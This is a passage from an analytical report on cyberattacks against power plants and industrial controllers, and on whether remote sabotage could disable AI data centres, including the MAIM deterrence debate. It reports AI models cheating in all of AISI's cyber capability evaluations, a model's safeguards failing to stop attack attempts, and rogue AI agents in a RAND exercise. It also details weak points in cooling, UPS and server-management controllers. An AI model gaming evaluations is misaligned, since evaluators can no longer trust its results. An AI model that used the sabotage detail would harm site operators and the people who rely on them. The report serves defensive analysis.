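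The attackers reached the plant from one of the wind farms, through a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with remote sites. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack by this route and advises plants to treat such networks as untrusted. A channel that lets a distant authority supervise or stop equipment can also let an intruder in. A government that required data centres to accept remote shutdown orders would add such a channel to every site.

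### US controllers and a British power plant

The attackers in the Polish case worked their way through several networks, but others have found controllers connected directly to the internet. In April 2026 the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE and CNMF warned of such attacks in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. They said a group linked to Iran had been disrupting PLCs at water, energy and local government sites since at least March. A few victims had their operations disrupted and lost money.

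The group also altered the information on operators' displays, which could mislead staff, as happened at Natanz. The agencies had previously reported similar activity by CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which compromised at least 75 devices in a campaign that began in November 2023.

The attacks became more serious in late July, when intruders began disrupting dozens of US water and wastewater plants across 12 states, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026). Some sites flooded, taps lost pressure and some authorities told customers to boil their water. US agencies blamed Iran. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber analyst, thought the attacks continued the campaign against PLCs.

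That same month, hackers linked to Iran shut down a British power plant for four days, according to a Telegraph report by Tony Diver, Rozina Sabur and Matt Oliver. Paganini (2026), in *UK Power Plant Disabled for Four Days by Iran-Linked Hackers*, quotes their description of the attack as "unprecedented" and himself calls it "confirmed". The government acknowledged only an incident at a "small-scale energy generator", and as of late August it had not formally blamed Iran or anyone else.

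The National's *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant* (2026) identifies CyberAv3ngers as the suspected group. The government has not named the plant or said how the attackers got in, and nobody has established a link to the American water attacks. Under the grading used for the earlier cases, the evidence for the stoppage is an official statement without details, and the evidence for the attribution is press reports.

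The Financial Times described the site as a "peaker", a plant that runs only when demand is high or wind is low. Many British peakers run for just a few hours a week, so the four-day outage may have reduced generation very little, and the owner may have had little reason to hurry. The Jerusalem Post reported that Michael Shanks, the energy minister, called the generator "tiny" and said that nobody had lost power.

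A government source told The Telegraph that the plant was also too small to be legally required to report cyber incidents. Consistent with this, The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) says the National Cyber Security Centre is understood to have received no reports of outages from regulated power-station operators. A count based only on mandatory reports would have missed what may be Britain's first power-plant shutdown by hackers.

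### Preparation and length of outage

It would be natural to expect attackers who prepare for longer to cause longer outages. These cases do not follow that pattern.

| Case | Known preparation | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | At least six months | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to about six hours; remote control impaired for months |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Probably months | Kyiv lost about a fifth of its electricity | A little over an hour |
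| Triton, 2017 | Possibly three years | Two unplanned shutdowns | No firm public figure |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | At least three weeks at some sites | Grid operators lost remote control | No loss of generation |
| Large Polish heat plant, 2025 | Possibly nine months | Security software blocked the malware | No outage |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | 11 days | A turbine and water treatment stopped | A short interruption |
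| US controllers, 2026 | Unknown | Disrupted controllers and false displays | No firm public figure |
| British power plant, 2026 | Unknown | A small generator stopped | Reportedly four days |

Attackers had access to the Ukrainian companies for at least six months before they cut power for about six hours. At the smaller Polish plant, attackers stopped a turbine after 11 days. Triton took the longest known preparation and ended in a shutdown that the attackers probably did not want.

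The length of an outage seems to depend more on the victim's preparation than on the attack. The Ukrainian companies had breakers that their staff knew how to close by hand. The smaller Polish plant had backup copies of its controllers' programs. Without them, engineers might have had to rewrite the programs, and the outage could have lasted much longer. A data centre's owner can prepare for an attack in the same way, but anyone who wants to undo a shutdown order can also make these preparations.

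Longer preparation seems to give attackers better access and let them cause more precise effects. Attackers can open a breaker or stop a controller with little knowledge of the process behind it, but they need a great deal of that knowledge to interfere with a safety system without tripping it. Even a well-resourced group failed to do this in Saudi Arabia.

The preparation times are rough. They generally start from the earliest trace that investigators found, and the attackers in Poland erased many logs, so the real times could be longer. Intruders may also spend months idle, waiting for an order. Both Ukrainian attacks and the Polish ones came in the second half of December, which suggests that the attackers chose the date and may have been ready earlier.

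The cases suggest that an attacker might need only weeks of access to interrupt an AI data centre for hours or days. They offer little evidence that taking away control alone would keep a site down for months, unless the attacker could keep coming back after each recovery.

### Whether AI shortens the preparation

The best public evidence on AI comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

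In April 2026 no model could complete the industrial range, Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts but failed on Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not complete Cooling Tower either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

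Within weeks, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate range in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. In February, AISI estimated from separate tests of narrower skills that the length of task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both later exceeded that trend.

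The earlier failure on ordinary computers is informative because real attackers also spent much of their effort there. In Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and Poland, they had to get through ordinary computers or network equipment before they could reach the industrial controls. A model that is good at this part could shorten the preparation even if it were no help with the industrial controls.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that models anyone can download are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. One such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the corporate range in 1 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Cost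 is unlikely to deter a serious attacker, since a full attempt on a range cost about $85 with the closed models AISI priced and much less with some downloadable ones.

The tests are easier than real attacks in important ways. The model starts with access to the network, a route to the goal is guaranteed to exist, nobody is defending the system, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The tests also lack the kind of security software that saved the large Polish heat plant. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may overstate a model's skill.

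Other features of the tests make the results too low. AISI limited how much computing each attempt could use and expects that models would do better with more. The Cooling Tower result is also from May, and developers have since released stronger models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best current models could probably succeed more than three times in ten on the same range.

According to The Next Web, five US agencies warned in August 2026 that attackers were using AI-written scripts to break into internet-connected programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at water, manufacturing and energy sites. The warning is evidence that attackers find AI useful, but it does not show how much time AI saves them or whether they could have broken in without it.

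AI can probably save the most time on attacks that were already fairly simple. If a model finds the way through each network, a small group can attack many poorly defended sites at once. An operation like Triton also requires detailed knowledge of one plant, and a seven-step simulation is weak evidence that a model could supply that knowledge. An AI data centre should be better defended than a small water utility, but the contractors and suppliers who connect to its building systems may not be.

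Faster preparation would also give defenders less warning. At the large Polish heat plant, signs of intruders appeared months before the attack, and staff could have acted on them. If AI shortens those months to a day or two, an operator will have to rely more on automatic defences and on a recovery plan that staff have practised.

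## What a remote attacker could damage in an AI data centre

There is no well-documented public case of a remote attacker wrecking an AI data centre. The attacks on power grids and plants show which kinds of controllers intruders have reached, and accidents at data centres show what happens when the equipment such controllers run fails. Such accidents are common. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, blames most of the year's major outages on software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks, although the list includes drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Middle East.

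Failures differ most in what it takes to recover from them. A pause ends when staff restart undamaged machines, usually within hours or days. A long outage lasts weeks or months, typically while the owner waits for a part. Lasting damage means something needs repair or replacement, but it may cause no outage if the site has a spare.

Accidents are an imperfect guide to attacks. An attacker could obstruct repairs, so sabotage might take longer to fix. But an attacker also has to get in and cause the fault deliberately, while a careless contractor can cause it by chance. Much of the public detail about accidents comes from the operators, who have little reason to dwell on their mistakes. Most of the sites below run ordinary cloud or financial computing, which gives off less heat per rack than AI training.

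| Accident | First fault | What stopped the computers | Reported length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Sydney area, August 2023 | A dip in grid voltage | Staff shut down two halls after chillers failed to restart | Up to 46 hours |
| Equinix, Singapore, October 2023 | An incorrect signal closed chilled-water valves | Heat | About 14 hours |
| CyrusOne, near Chicago, November 2025 | Staff prepared cooling towers for winter incorrectly | Heat | About 10 hours |
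| Google, Netherlands, July 2026 | A three-millisecond drop in grid voltage | Automatic and manual shutdowns in an overheated hall | Almost 15 hours |
| Google, London, October 2026 | A cable fault, then an error in a PLC's program | Batteries ran out | About 6 hours |

### The grid connection

The attacks in Ukraine and Poland showed that intruders can reach the breakers and relays of energy companies. A data centre's own switchgear uses similar devices, so a remote attacker could plausibly cut a site off from the grid. Batteries and generators would then take over, so the likely result is a pause, or nothing that users notice. Most sites aim for at least 12 hours of backup power, according to Simonovich and Beato's *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*.

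A much smaller disturbance can cause an outage if the site's equipment responds badly. The Dutch outage began with a three-millisecond voltage drop, according to Google Cloud (2026), and the Australian one began with a voltage dip after an electrical storm. An intruder in a utility's network might therefore affect a data centre without entering the data centre's own systems. But short dips are routine on any grid and usually pass without incident, and in the published cases something else also went wrong.

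The most likely lasting damage at this stage would be a broken transformer. An attacker who disabled its protective relays would leave it exposed to the next fault. However, no remote attacker is publicly known to have destroyed a large transformer. Fuses, mechanical pressure relief and the utility's own breakers would also still give some protection.

A lost transformer could cause a long outage because replacements are slow to arrive. Some sites would keep running, though. Google's London site, for example, has two complete power paths for every critical load, so it can normally run on one.

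Problems in a data centre can also spread to the grid. Song and colleagues cite events in which interactions between large loads and power electronics caused oscillations across the grid.

### Batteries and generators

In the usual online design, all the servers' power passes through the UPS, so a command to turn off its output would stop them at once. An intruder may be able to send this command. Claroty, a company that sells security for industrial equipment, found serious weaknesses in the network cards of a common make of UPS, according to TechRadar's *A single cyber incident can lead to physical disruption, create safety hazards*. The manufacturer fixed them before Claroty published. Losing power probably wouldn't damage the servers, and staff could connect them straight to the grid through the manual bypass, so the attack would likely interrupt the servers' work only temporarily.

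An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) can fail without an attack. Slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), a US government research centre, describe a failure that began with a blown inverter, the part of a UPS that produces alternating current for the servers. All the chillers and water pumps stopped, and staff began shutting down computers to reduce the heat. They restored power by putting the affected equipment on bypass.

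In February 2026 a fault spread from cooling to power at Nebius, a company that rents out AI processors. A cable feeding the cooling system short-circuited and drew so much current that a UPS breaker opened, and some servers briefly lost power and rebooted. Because power and cooling depend on each other, assessing them separately may miss how one fault can affect both.

The program in a PLC caused the London outage of October 2026. The site had two grid feeds, and staff had opened the breaker on one of them for repairs. An underground cable fault then cut the other. The PLC that starts the generators measured voltage on the grid side of the open breaker, where the first feed was still live, so it detected a healthy supply and sent no start signal. The backup PLC ran the same program and used the same sensors. This was a common-cause failure like the one that Triton exposed in Saudi Arabia,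 but a configuration mistake caused it rather than malware.

Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the PLC blocked the command because of the same misleading voltage reading. They then manually switched the site to a standby grid connection. The batteries ran out during the transfer, about seven minutes after the cable fault. According to Google Cloud (2026), power returned to the halls 80 minutes later, but most customers had to wait nearly five hours more. Storage devices had lost power abruptly, and engineers held back other services until they had checked the data.

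An intruder who changed the PLC's program could cause the same failure deliberately, and investigators might take it for a mistake. The outage would probably still end within hours at a site like this one, because staff could switch to the standby connection without using the PLC. Google has since corrected the program, and the site's staff now practise the emergency procedure twice per shift.

The Aurora test showed that commands can destroy a generator. Mechanical overspeed trips protect some engines from commands that would run them too fast. Losing a generator would affect a data centre only if the grid also failed. A large site has several generators, but this gives less protection if a central controller commands them all, as in London.

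Past accidents suggest that a fault in power or cooling equipment is most likely to do lasting damage by starting a fire. Google Cloud (2023) reported that in Paris in April 2023, water leaked from a cooling pipe into a UPS room and led to a fire, which forced an evacuation and a power shutdown. Two years earlier, a fire in Strasbourg destroyed a data centre belonging to the French company OVHcloud. Jeffrey Knight, an industrial security adviser, cites it in CyberScoop's *Why ‘secure-by-design’ systems are non-negotiable in the AI era* as an example of how failures in fire protection and cooling can escalate. There is no public case of an attacker remotely starting a fire in a data centre. Fire-resistant walls, fuses and ordinary sprinkler heads, which open when they get hot, work without a controller.

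### Cooling

Intruders have already reached the cooling controls of buildings. In the 2011 case on Weiss's list, the reported effect was that a US government building became too warm. Office workers can tolerate that for a day but servers can't, so similar access to a data centre's cooling could have a much larger effect.

One incorrect signal can disrupt a data centre's cooling, as the failure in Singapore showed. On 14 October 2023, a contractor's error at an Equinix data centre produced a signal that closed valves on the chilled-water tanks, according to NTU Singapore's *Disruptions to critical services highlight urgent need to dig deep*. The hall overheated, and the computers of two banks, DBS and Citibank, shut down. Valves designed to open when they lose power or signal would not have helped, because these valves had lost neither.

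The Singapore government estimates that customers failed to complete about 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions (Mondo Visione, *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption*, 2023). Both banks had backup data centres that they tested every year, but neither could fully recover using them because of network problems the tests had not revealed.

The Chicago-area outage stopped trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest financial exchanges. Staff and contractors at CyrusOne's data centre had not followed the standard procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). Carrier Management (2025), citing a confidential account of the incident, reports that the first repair attempts made the overheating worse. Industry executives partly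 blamed a lack of automatic controls that could have overridden the mistake. More automation would probably have shortened this outage, but it would also give an intruder more equipment to control.

Microsoft's outage was the longest of the five. The voltage dip on the evening of 30 August 2023 tripped some of the cooling units, and five chillers would not restart despite repeated attempts by staff. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus* explains that the chillers had not sent their pumps the signal to run. The timeline in Brent Ozar's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) shows that the decision to shut down two halls came almost three hours after the dip. With the servers off, the chillers cooled enough to start again, according to Data Center Dynamics.

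The computers took much longer to recover than the cooling did. Information Age reports that users had problems until the afternoon of 1 September. Microsoft at first blamed a staff shortage and temporarily raised the on-site team from three to seven. Michael Hughes, its head of data-centre operations in the region, later said that the figure of three covered only the people available to reset the chillers. Data Center Dynamics later noted that a better restart procedure might have helped more than extra staff.

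In the Netherlands the chillers still had electricity, but their controller had gone offline and the pumps did not restart. The chillers shut down because no water was flowing through them. Construction work had made a spare cooling source unavailable. Staff eventually restored the flow by switching the pumps from automatic to manual control, and the cooling had fully recovered less than five hours after the fault. They then gave the chiller controllers a dedicated portable UPS.

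A cooling failure can also cause a power loss. In May 2026, overheating at an Amazon data centre in Virginia caused some servers to lose power, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lost its transaction services for nearly seven hours, Quartz (2026) reports.

These accidents suggest that an attacker who controlled a site's cooling could probably stop its computers for hours or a few days. Hand controls on pumps and valves would do the most to limit how long the outage lasts, provided somebody on site knows how to use them. The outage could last longer if the attacker kept undoing the repairs.

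To cause a long outage, an attacker would probably have to break chillers or pumps, which are harder to replace than servers. Many chillers shut themselves down when water flow or pressure goes outside set limits, as the Dutch ones did. This protects the chiller but stops it cooling the computers. Some of these limits are enforced by physical switches and others by code, so an owner has to check which kind a particular machine has. Apart from Weiss, who mentions chiller motors without giving evidence, no one has publicly suggested that attackers have broken such equipment.

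### A heat budget for one rack

Dense AI racks leave much less time for repairs than these sites had. Take a rack that draws 130 kilowatts and has 200 litres of water in its cooling loop. Suppose that the pumps keep running but nothing removes heat from the water. Warming a litre of water by 1°C takes about 4,180 joules, and the rack produces 130,000 joules of heat every second. The water therefore warms at

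130,000 ÷ (200 × 4,180) ≈ 0.16°C per second.

If the water can warm by 15°C before the chips become too hot, that margin lasts about 96 seconds.

The figures are only illustrative. Doubling the water or halving the power would double the time. A large tank of chilled water could provide many more minutes, although in Singapore the closed valves were on tanks of this kind.

If the pump stops, the water heats up much faster, because only the water right next to the chip can absorb its heat. A chip drawing one kilowatt would warm a tenth of a litre by about 2.4°C a second, reaching the same 15°C rise in about six seconds. The metal around the chip would also absorb some heat, so the real time would be a little longer.

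By comparison, the Dutch hall took about two hours to reach 44°C. Microsoft's staff had nearly three hours to try restarting the chillers before they shut the halls down. Nobody could diagnose a fault and decide to shut down in 96 seconds, so a dense AI hall depends on automatic protection.

### Thermal cut-offs in the chips

The last layer of that protection is inside the processor. When its sensors detect a temperature above a first limit, the chip throttles, lowering its speed and usually its voltage to produce less heat. With no cooling at all, even a throttled chip keeps getting hotter. At a higher limit, it stops and signals the power regulators to switch off. Losing cooling therefore usually shuts the processors down rather than ruining them.

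These protections depend on software to different degrees. Staff or management software can shut down a hall early, but an intruder might block the command. A baseboard management controller can turn off a hot server, but it runs firmware that an attacker could change. Throttling usually relies on the processor's own firmware. In many designs the final cut-off is a circuit on the chip that works even if the operating system has crashed, which makes it the hardest of these protections to defeat remotely.

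Even the final cut-off may not be fully independent. In some designs, firmware may set the temperature limit, and the regulators that must switch off may have adjustable settings of their own. A cut-off that works when the operating system crashes could therefore still fail if someone has changed the firmware. Anyone relying on it needs the manufacturer's design documents or a test of the actual hardware.

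Other parts of the hall have their own limits and respond differently. In the Netherlands, six storage clusters shut themselves down about an hour after the cooling stopped. Staff had to turn off many other machines remotely, which took until three and a half hours after the fault and worked only for machines they could still reach over the network. Google is now working on faster automatic shutdown for one of the affected services.

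The Dutch equipment seems to have survived well. All six clusters were running again within three hours of cooling being restored, and Google found the affected customer servers healthy after restarting them. In Sydney, Microsoft powered down its halls to avoid damage, according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney*. The Register's *Microsoft admits slim staff and broken automation contributed to Azure outage* (2023) reports that heat still damaged some of the storage hardware. Lost cooling can therefore cause some lasting damage, but these cases don't suggest that it would destroy most of a site's processors.

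### Server management and the chips themselves

An intruder who controlled the management network could turn off a site's servers without touching its power or cooling. Guo and Tomlinson list several known kinds of weakness in baseboard management controllers, including leaked passwords, insecure remote interfaces, memory errors and ways of moving from the controller into the server. If the attacker only turned the servers off, the outage would end once staff regained control.

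Corrupted firmware could take much longer to fix. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk, so staff might have to visit every server. If each visit took half an hour, 10,000 servers would need 5,000 hours of work, or two and a half weeks for 50 technicians working 40 hours a week. An operator that could safely reload firmware in bulk would finish much sooner. If the servers needed new circuit boards, the outage could last months.

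Researchers have also reported that management software can permanently damage a processor. A hardware root of trust, a fixed component that checks firmware before it runs, would make it harder for an attacker to install altered firmware. It would not stop someone with a stolen administrator's password from misusing the controller's ordinary functions, so operators also need to restrict who can reach the management network.

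Customers could also attack a data centre. Guo and Tomlinson include power and thermal attacks among the risks of letting several customers share the same hardware, although they describe no actual case. Customers can run programs on the processors without breaking in, so limits on power and temperature have to work even when a customer is hostile.

Losing a few processors would matter little, because operators of large AI sites already expect some to fail. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware failures happen daily and sometimes hourly. Training software therefore saves its progress at regular checkpoints, and some systems can recompute only the part of a step that a fault interrupted. Checkpoints also limit how much work a sudden shutdown destroys, but only if the storage that holds them survives. This is one reason Google's engineers in London spent hours on the storage devices before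 they restored customers' access.

Frequent failures could also hide sabotage, because staff might blame ordinary faults for the damaged processors, as happened with the centrifuges at Natanz. But the saboteur would have to work slowly to stay hidden, and slow losses are easier to replace.

### Weaknesses in the controllers and how to fix them

The published weaknesses in UPS, cooling and management controllers mostly belong to a few classes. Some devices accept commands from anyone who can reach them over the network. For example, Claroty found that an attacker could have taken complete control of a widely used cooling controller without a password. Other devices expose their passwords or accept new firmware without checking where it came from. In many cases the device works properly, but a supplier has an unmonitored remote connection to it.

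Manufacturers can fix faults in the code, and both manufacturers in Claroty's research did so before it was published. A fix protects a site only once the operator has installed it, and OT updates are slow. Operators can reduce the risk sooner by taking the device off the internet and limiting which computers can connect to it.

Knight recommends dividing a site's OT into separate networks, so that an intruder who reaches the building management system cannot go on to the generators or batteries. He also wants remote users to pass through a single guarded computer, with strong authentication and permissions that expire. Simonovich and Beato add that staff should monitor power, cooling and door access together, so that they can recognise serious problems more quickly.

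Knight favours data diodes for the most important boundaries. These hardware links let readings out of a network and physically block anything from coming in. They give strong protection against a remote attacker who has no other way in. But they would also block remote orders to shut equipment down, so a site that has to obey such orders would need another channel for them.

*When Cyber Meets Concrete*, by the consultancy BRG, describes an incident in which several of these weaknesses combined. A midsized company's data centre went offline for several hours, which BRG blames on insecure building management systems, over-trusted suppliers, weak monitoring and human error. A consultancy's account is weaker evidence than a published forensic report, but an outage of several hours is consistent with the accidents.

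Official guidance for this equipment is incomplete. In their draft, which NIST released in July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson leave facility OT to later work and note that AI data centres still lack their own established security standards. Until NIST completes that work, operators can adapt its general OT guide from 2023.

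## Whether sabotage could hold back another country's AI

A remote attacker could probably stop an AI data centre for hours or days, but a government trying to hold back a rival's AI would have to delay a whole national effort for much longer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that major powers can cause such a delay, and that the threat of sabotage could keep any of them from racing ahead. Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They called the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which a country that strikes first can expect a devastating strike in return.

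### The case for mutual sabotage

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. If only one country had such a system, it might develop new weapons so quickly that it could dominate even nuclear powers. It might also lose control of the system, endangering everyone else. Either way, rivals would have a strong reason to disable the project before it succeeded.

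Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that states would also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and security at most AI companies is lax. Protecting a project against a determined state would take time and money that its developers would rather spend on competing.

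A country could start by covertly spoiling a rival's training runs and, if the rival carried on, escalate to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors.

The three proposers expect this to be stable because a country has less reason to seek dominance if it knows rivals will disrupt the attempt. They want governments to tell each other which projects would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. They also advise against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement will last for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

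The idea of attacking data centres to stop AI is older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI. Its members would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. MAIM could begin without such an agreement.

### Getting in early enough

David Abecassis, one of the critics, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. The difference matters for remote sabotage because preparation can take months. Intruders spent at least six months inside the Ukrainian electricity companies before the 2015 blackout, although attackers at a Polish heat plant needed only 11 days. A state that began work after detecting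 a recursion might have time to sabotage it on Hendrycks and Khoja's timetable, but probably not on Abecassis's.

States would therefore want to break in well beforehand and stay hidden. Hendrycks and Khoja think that preparing such attacks is already part of the job of military cyber units, even when tensions are low. But hidden access doesn't last indefinitely, because defenders may find the intruders or replace the equipment the intruders depend on. Defenders who find intruders will have trouble telling whether they were there as a deterrent or to prepare a first strike.

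Remote attacks also often fail to have the intended effect. The group behind Triton probably shut down the Saudi plant by accident, and the part of the malware used against Ukraine's grid in 2016 that was meant to disable protective relays did not work. Both groups were capable and well prepared. A government that wanted to send a measured warning could easily do too little or too much damage.

Quick repair is a bigger problem for the theory. Most victims in the public record had their equipment working again within hours or days, and the plant at Natanz survived even Stuxnet. Regular checkpoints would also limit how much work an AI developer lost in a sudden stop.

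Secretly spoiling a training run might cause a longer delay than stopping the machines, since the developer could spend weeks on a model before noticing that something was wrong. No state is publicly known to have done this. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. That could slow a rival's expansion, but the chips it already had would keep running.

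### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

The best evidence on how long an attack can close a data centre comes from Iranian drone strikes on Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in early March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another struck close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and firefighting caused water damage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

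Iran's strikes on AWS facilities disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* describes this as possibly the first time anyone has targeted data centres in a war.

AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", separate data centres that can back one another up if one has a fire or a power cut. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans failed because they rely on other zones in the same region.

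Customers who could use another region recovered much faster. The software company Kong had restored read-only access to part of its Middle East service by the evening of 2 March and was still restoring the rest in another region, according to its incident log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Early repair estimates were far too optimistic. The data company Snowflake told customers that its cloud provider expected to need "a day or more" to restore power, according to Snowflake's *AWS* incident report.

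By the end of April, Amazon expected restoration to take several months and had stopped billing customers in the region, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026), and in April the loss of a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline.

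On 15 September AWS gave up trying to restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers had already moved, either by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

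No well-documented remote attack has closed a site for nearly as long. Drones can wreck a building, but staff can usually restart the equipment after a remote attack. The continuing war may also explain part of the delay, because there is little point in rebuilding a site that is likely to be attacked again.

The strikes closed the sites but did not stop most of the work done there. The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but has not disclosed whether the strikes affected it. There is no public evidence that the strikes slowed American AI development.

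### Spare capacity

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney predicted this kind of recovery. They argued that a developer could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move training to another, and that new methods of spreading training over many sites would make a project even harder to stop.

However, a large training run is much harder to move than a bank's payment system. The bank needs only a small share of another region's servers, while the training run may need tens of thousands of specialised processors that other customers are already using. Justin Copie, whose company is an AWS partner, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is. A government that considered the project vital could order other users off the machines, but those users' work would suffer instead.

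A rough estimate of the delay is the share of a project's computing that an attack takes offline, multiplied by how long it stays offline. The table applies this to an imaginary project.

| What the attack stops | For how long | Computing time lost |
|---|---|---|
| All ten of the project's equal-sized sites | Three days | Three days |
| One of ten equal-sized sites | Six months | About 18 days |
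| The project's only site | Six months | Six months |

The estimate assumes that the project can keep working at its remaining sites and cannot borrow computing from anyone else. If all ten sites were working together on one training run, losing one might stop the others until engineers reorganised the job. Borrowed capacity would shorten every delay in the table.

Wildeford and Delaney thought China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote. A delay of 18 days would barely change a gap of that size. To close it, the trailing country would have to disable most of its rival's large sites or attack them repeatedly. Mazarr, a researcher at the US policy research organisation RAND, believes this makes the threat not credible. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland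 without using nuclear weapons.

An attacker might not need to hit hundreds of sites. If only three or four were large enough for a recursion, losing them could matter far more than losing three or four average sites. A short delay could also matter more during a recursion, because a lead of a few weeks might then mean a large difference in ability. In a reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggests that states could agree to keep their computing concentrated so that it stays vulnerable. The same person counts stealing a rival's model as sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft could have a longer effect than a power cut, but it would leave two countries with a dangerous model instead of one.

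MAIM requires data centres to remain vulnerable to sabotage, but their owners have commercial reasons to protect them. Customers learned from the Amazon strikes to keep copies in distant regions, and the UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These precautions make sense regardless of MAIM, but they make sabotage less effective. A country that deliberately left its data centres exposed to one rival would also leave them exposed to criminals and every other state.

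### Knowing when to attack and whether it worked

A state would need good intelligence to use sabotage as MAIM intends. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, warns that a government might attack a rival that is stockpiling chips only for an ordinary cloud service, or might miss a new algorithm and act too late. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but progress also depends on ideas, which satellite images don't show. Arnold's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 and had cost much less to develop than leading American models.

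Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence raises the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM's inspections would help. That is plausible if rivals agree to inspections, but MAIM is supposed to work before they agree.

The attacker would face the same difficulty afterwards. AWS published its losses because customers needed to know what had happened to their data. A secret AI project would have no such reason to disclose its losses, and its owner could move the work elsewhere while pretending that the attack had succeeded. An attacker who could not tell whether the attack had worked might attack again unnecessarily or stop too soon.

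The target may not realise it was attacked either, as happened at Natanz and at the smaller Polish heat plant. This weakens two of Hendrycks and Khoja's replies. They say that MAIM can work even if nobody can attribute the sabotage, because the risk of disruption is itself a deterrent. They also say that an attacker can use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. But a rival that mistakes sabotage for a fault won't get the warning, and an attacker who explains the sabotage gives up the chance to deny it. A developer that knew about sabotage in general might still fear it, but this would deter it less than a clear warning.

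Attribution also mattered in a RAND exercise on a different kind of crisis, in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the participants needed to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response.

### Whether the threat would keep the peace

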